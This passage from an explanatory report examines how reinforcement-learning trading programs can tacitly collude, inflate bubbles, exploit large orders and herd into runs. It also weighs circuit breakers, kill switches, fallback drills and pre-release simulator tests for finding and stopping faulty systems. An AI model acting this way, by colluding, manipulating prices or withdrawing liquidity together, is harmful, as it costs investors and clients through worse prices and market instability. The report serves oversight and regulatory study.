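The first four signs are measurements that a program can compare with a threshold faster than anyone can read them. Someone has to explain the last two before choosing a response, and taking a few minutes to think does little harm when a problem has taken weeks to develop. A news report is harder to handle because it requires both speed and judgement. The desk could widen its spread automatically when prices jump and let the trader decide whether to go further.

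### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tested how well people supervise a live trading system that uses reinforcement learning, and no public field study appears to compare the quotes traders overrode with those they left alone. Asparouhova and colleagues mention their separate research on software that adjusts its own algorithms to reach a goal, but their published experiment used only software with fixed rules.

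A bank could collect its own evidence by planting unannounced faults in market replays like those suggested for training juniors. It should record separately how long the trader takes to notice, decide and act, because each delay has a different remedy. Some sessions should contain no fault, or a trader could get a perfect score by stopping the policy every time. The bank would need many drills, because even if its traders caught all 20 of 20 planted faults, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

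## Collusion, herding and the case for a market-wide stop

A trader who catches every fault on their own desk can still miss a problem that arises only from how different banks' systems interact. Suppose several banks' learned policies settle on a spread of 2.4 pips for the euro, when competition should have brought it down to 2. A client who buys or sells €10 million pays about $200 extra, because each trade costs the client half the spread. No alarm goes off, because each bank's screens show steady profits, small inventories and quotes well inside the limits.

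Programs that learn separately could learn to collude without any contact, which economists call algorithmic collusion. They could also all learn to sell or withdraw from the market at the same moment, which is called herding.

### How two learners stop competing

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a new asset is traded each period. Two informed speculators know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell at random, other investors buy whenever the price falls below its usual level, and a market maker sets the price after receiving the orders.

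Each speculator is a separate Q-learning program. It observes the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, then picks one of 15 order sizes. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values for each asset, it has 46,500 estimates to learn. The two programs never observe each other's orders and cannot exchange messages.

Every purchase pushes up the price, so each of the two speculators reduces the other's profit by buying. In an invented example, the asset usually trades at $100 but is worth $101 this time, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,200 units the speculators buy between them.

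| What they buy | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each, as competitors | $100.67 | $133 | $133 |
| 300 each, as a cartel | $100.50 | $150 | $150 |
| 450 and 300, when the first one cheats | $100.63 | $169 | $113 |

Both do better if both hold back, but each can gain by cheating. Without an agreement, they would normally end up buying 400 each.

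The programs held back anyway. Dou and colleagues measure collusion as the share of the cartel's extra profit that the programs capture:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When there was little random trading, the average was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% higher than under competition. In the example above, each speculator would earn about $146 instead of $133.

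Collusion hurts other investors because they trade at worse prices and learn less about the asset from the price. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the true value under competition but only half of the way under a cartel. In the simulations too, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity. Increasing the number of speculators from two to nine weakened the collusion, so the risk is greatest in markets with few informed firms.

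### Punishment and fear

Dou and colleagues found that the programs reach this outcome by two routes, depending on how noisy the market is. In a quiet market, the last price reveals roughly how much the speculators bought, and the programs learn to punish cheating:

1. At first the programs choose orders at random. Large orders do well, so both programs come to favour them.
2. Once both place large orders, profits fall, and so do the programs' estimates of what large orders are worth.
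3. Occasional experiments reveal that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately.
4. Small orders keep price moves moderate, so both programs go on placing them. After a strong price move, both go back to large orders, which hurts whoever caused the move.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders after the programs had been trained. The programs did not react to an order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual size. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made them trade more aggressively by a similar amount, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' observations, the extra profit disappeared.

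In a noisy market, the price reveals too little for punishment to work, but the programs still earn more than they would by competing because they have learned to avoid large orders. Suppose a large order earns 50 half the time and loses 30 otherwise, for an average of 10, while a small order always earns 8. The program correctly estimates the large order at 10 and has a learning rate of 0.1. One loss lowers the estimate to 10 + 0.1 × (−30 − 10) = 6, so the program switches to small orders and may never correct the estimate. One gain raises the estimate to 14, but the program then keeps placing large orders, and their results correct the error.

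Bad luck has a longer-lasting effect on what a trading program learns than good luck does. If both programs develop this bias, they both trade less aggressively and both profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, the other did not react.

The two routes to collusion need different remedies. Giving programs less memory of past prices might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the bias against large orders.

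### Whether it could happen in a real market

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. They define collusion by its results: the programs earn more than competitors would, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Brown has a fair point about blame, because a firm whose program has learned to avoid large orders has not conspired with anyone. Investors get the same poor price whether or not firms conspired, but competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here.

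The study concerns speculators, but market makers may also learn to compete less aggressively. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong modelled competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, and that these settled on spreads wider than the competitive level. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo also found that Q-learning market makers quote prices above the competitive level. These market makers do not observe past prices, as Dou and colleagues note, so they probably reached those prices without learning to punish each other.

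A stronger objection is that simulated programs need to train for a long time in stable conditions, while real markets and the competitors in them change too quickly. Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted a second and the market was open for six and a half hours a day, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000.

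Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't train their programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first, and the researchers could finish an experiment of 1,000 sessions within six hours on their own computers.

Training in a simulator deals with the time that learning takes, but not with the competitors. A bank's simulator contains the bank's guesses about its rivals, whose programs trained against different guesses. Programs trained separately may react to different price moves, so punishment might not work between them. Avoidance of large orders seems more likely to survive the move to live trading, because each program can learn it alone in a noisy simulator. The experiments don't test this, because their programs trained together.

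Newer methods also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two sellers, each using a neural-network method that can choose any price. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one period a second. In 36% of simulations, a seller could no longer gain by deviating for one period, because its rival had learned to punish it. But the sellers had constant costs and faced demand that never changed at random. The result weakens the claim that learning to collude takes a very long time, though it may still require stable conditions.

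None of these studies shows that real trading programs have learned to collude. The working paper by Dou and colleagues has also not completed peer review. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise and resubmit it but had not accepted it.

### Moving prices and exploiting large orders

Programs that look further ahead may learn to manipulate prices. Goldstein (2026), in slides for the European Central Bank's (ECB) annual forum, described follow-up work with Dou and Ji. The planning programs learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then to unwind their positions together, causing a crash-like reversal.

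Position limits might not prevent this. Suppose two firms each cap their program at 20,000 shares, and a combined purchase of 40,000 raises the price by 4%. Neither program breaks its limit, and each firm's supervisor sees only a profitable position. The evidence is still a brief account of a simulation. It concerns traders who buy and sell, unlike the program in FMSB's conceptual example, which places large orders only to cancel them.

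A fund's large order is simpler to exploit. If the fund buys in equal slices at regular intervals, it pushes up the price predictably, and a market maker that recognises the pattern can buy first. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, tested this with a learning market maker in a simulated order book. They told the market maker whether a large order was present and whether it was a buy or a sell order, which a real market maker would have to work out.

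The market maker learned to handle large buy orders but not large sell orders. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, rose from about 40 to 150 during large buy orders but fell from 38 to −5 during large sell orders. The values are unrealistically high, so only the changes are informative. The market maker tended to hold shares even when it had information that a large seller was pushing down the price.

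The fund's trading costs still fell when the market maker was present. On buy orders, its slippage, the gap between the price at the start of the order and the price it achieved, fell from 7.05 basis points without the market maker to 0.24 with it. On a $10 million order, that would reduce the cost from $7,050 to $240. On sell orders, slippage fell from 10.36 to 2.31 basis points. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker may have steadied prices, but part of the improvement may come simply from adding another trader to the market.

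The study used only 20 test sessions for each type of order, so it is modest evidence that a program can profit from knowing about a large order, and it does not show that investors suffer. Jafree and colleagues cite research by Cartea, Chang and Graumans that found high-frequency traders colluding at the expense of slower ones, but they don't say whether those traders used learned policies.

### When everyone leaves at once

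A market can price an asset well even if its traders are poor judges, provided their errors are independent. Suppose ten traders each misjudge a share's value by about 10 cents. Their average is typically off by only about 3 cents if their errors are unrelated, but by 10 cents if they all rely on the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that programs trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors.

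In the ECB research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated what such programs might do in a run on a mutual fund. Each investor chooses to stay or redeem its shares. Redeeming pays a small but certain amount, while staying could pay more or nothing. A weak fund fails whatever the investors do, a strong one survives even if everyone leaves, and the survival of a fund in between depends on how many stay.

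All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Each default during training lowers the program's estimate of the value of staying, until it always redeems. The bias against large orders arises in much the same way, but shared caution made the speculators richer, while it leaves these investors worse off.

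The simulation did not include market makers, but a pricing policy could learn a similar behavior. If it lost money whenever volatility rose in training, it might learn to quote very wide spreads as soon as volatility starts to rise. This protects a single desk, but if every desk does it, clients cannot trade at a reasonable price.

Ordinary safeguards can cause the same problem. Suppose ten dealers each switch to a wide fixed spread when volatility reaches a threshold. If their thresholds range from 9% to 18% in steps of one percentage point, a rise in volatility to 12% makes four of them switch. If all ten bought the same software and kept its default threshold of 12%, they all switch at once. Each firm's fallback has worked as intended, and no firm can tell from its own test results that the market is at risk.

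### Learned policies and language-model agents

Anand and colleagues ran the same experiment with investors built on large language models. These investors never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was moderate, identical investors with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so redemptions became unpredictable. Giving each investor slightly different private information about the fund made their decisions more alike, but it had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

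A safeguard that works for a language-model agent may fail for a pricing policy, and vice versa. The agent can read the news, interpret instructions and plan a series of actions. The pricing policy has a fixed list of inputs that doesn't include news, so it can't misread a headline, and it can change only what its designers let it control, such as a spread.

Recent official warnings mostly concern language-model agents and other autonomous systems. In her June 2026 speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could then amplify volatility in a stressed market.

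In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub are observing language-model agents in a simulated financial market to learn which design features could lead to herding. The findings may not apply to learned pricing policies, because the two technologies behaved differently in the fund experiment.

Breeden said the work could also explore remedies, such as including public policy goals in the agents' objectives. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this would mean adding a term to the reward, such as a penalty for withdrawing quotes in a crisis. A bank that did this would bear the cost while other market participants received most of the benefit, so few banks would do it voluntarily.

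She also asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce such a mechanism, propose a trigger or say who would operate it.

Other official work is at a similarly early stage. The Bank and the FCA run the AI Consortium, where experts from finance, technology and universities discuss how firms should govern autonomous agents. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Neither initiative gives a regulator the power to stop AI trading across a market.

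### What a circuit breaker can stop

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close triggers a circuit breaker that halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A pause gives firms time to find faulty orders and gives buyers time to arrive.

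A market-wide stop works without anyone having to identify the culprit, but many of the problems described here would not trigger one. Even Citigroup's mistaken sale, which pushed a broad index of European shares down by just over 4%, would not have reached the first US threshold.

| Problem | What one firm's screens show | Would a large price move trigger a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs learn to hold back | Steady profits | No, because prices barely move |
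| Programs create a bubble together | A profitable position within its limits | Perhaps, but only once the price crashes |
| A market maker exploits a large order | Higher profits | Probably not |
| Many policies sell or withdraw together | Losses, or a fallback working as intended | Yes, if the fall is large enough |

Circuit breakers are best suited to sudden herding. Anand and colleagues suggest them as one way to curb excessive withdrawals during turmoil. Circuit breakers would do little to help clients who pay slightly too much on every trade.

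A known threshold can also encourage selling, because traders want to get out before the halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the rule may not have caused the falls. But a reinforcement-learning policy could learn to sell before a halt if a halt during training trapped it in a losing position and so lowered its reward.

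Spot FX is harder to halt because banks also stream prices directly to clients, and stopping a trading venue would not interrupt those streams. A market-wide stop for policies like ING's would need cooperation from every major dealer and several governments.

### Finding the faulty system

To stop only the faulty AI systems and let everyone else trade, a regulator would first have to find them. EU firms must know which algorithm is responsible for each order they send to a venue, but a regulator can't tell from this whether the algorithm contains a learned policy or is malfunctioning. At Knight Capital, staff with full access to their own software took about 45 minutes to stop the trading. A regulator would have to diagnose many firms' systems from outside while prices were falling.

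The system selling most heavily may also be the wrong one to stop. Suppose one firm's policy sells 10,000 shares by mistake, and five other firms' policies respond to the falling price by selling 20,000 each. The mistake accounts for only 9% of the 110,000 shares sold, and stopping the five largest sellers would leave the faulty policy running.

In the collusion experiments, each program works as its designers intended, trading for its own profit, and the harm comes from the combination. Stopping either one would end the collusion but leave the other informed speculator without a competitor.

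Testing before release would suit this problem better than an emergency stop. A regulator could ask firms for copies of their frozen policies and run them together in a simulator. As Dou and colleagues did, it could briefly force one policy to compete harder and check whether the others punish it. It could also remove past prices from the policies' inputs and check whether profits fall. Neither test would detect policies that compete weakly because losses in training taught them to avoid aggressive moves, so the regulator would also have to compare prices with an estimate of the competitive level. Firms would probably resist handing over their most valuable software, and each weekly retraining would make the results less reliable.

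### Trading without the AI

Switching off AI systems during a crisis could remove buyers just when sellers need them, which could deepen the fall in prices that the stop was meant to prevent. Suppose ten market makers are each willing to buy 50,000 shares within 1% of the current price, and six of them use learned policies. All ten together can absorb a sale of 400,000 shares. If a regulator stops the six, the other four can buy only 200,000, and the seller must sell the rest at lower prices.

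A market-wide halt stops sellers as well as buyers, so it avoids the imbalance that arises when an AI-only stop removes buyers while others keep selling. But it also traps anyone who urgently needs cash or a hedge, and they may sell something else in a market that is still open. An AI-only stop is therefore more attractive when AI systems are doing most of the selling than when they are doing most of the buying, though a regulator may not know which is true until it has studied the trades.

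The economist Jon Danielsson raises the broader objection that the financial system may not function with its AI switched off. How serious this is depends on what counts as AI. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Switching all of that off would nearly close the market. A stop limited to reinforcement learning would affect far fewer systems, judging by the handful that firms have disclosed, and most of the market could probably keep trading. But it would not stop faulty forecasting models, which are much more common.

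Danielsson's objection would also become stronger if banks let their fallbacks and their traders' pricing skills decay. In a market-wide stop, every bank would need its fallback at once, so banks could not rely on each other for prices while they fixed their own systems.

A regulator could reduce this risk by ordering firms to switch their policies to fallbacks instead of shutting them down. If the normal spread is 2 pips and the fallback spread is 10, a client selling €10 million pays about $5,000 instead of $1,000, but can still trade. The order would do little good if the fallbacks had the same fault or could handle only small trades.

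No bank can test this alone, because clients who dislike the wider spread on its fallback go to a competitor. A useful test would have all the main dealers switch to their fallbacks together, first in a shared simulator and then for a few minutes in a calm market with small trade sizes. Regulators could then measure how much clients could still trade, and at what cost, before deciding whether a market-wide stop would be safe to use in a crisis.
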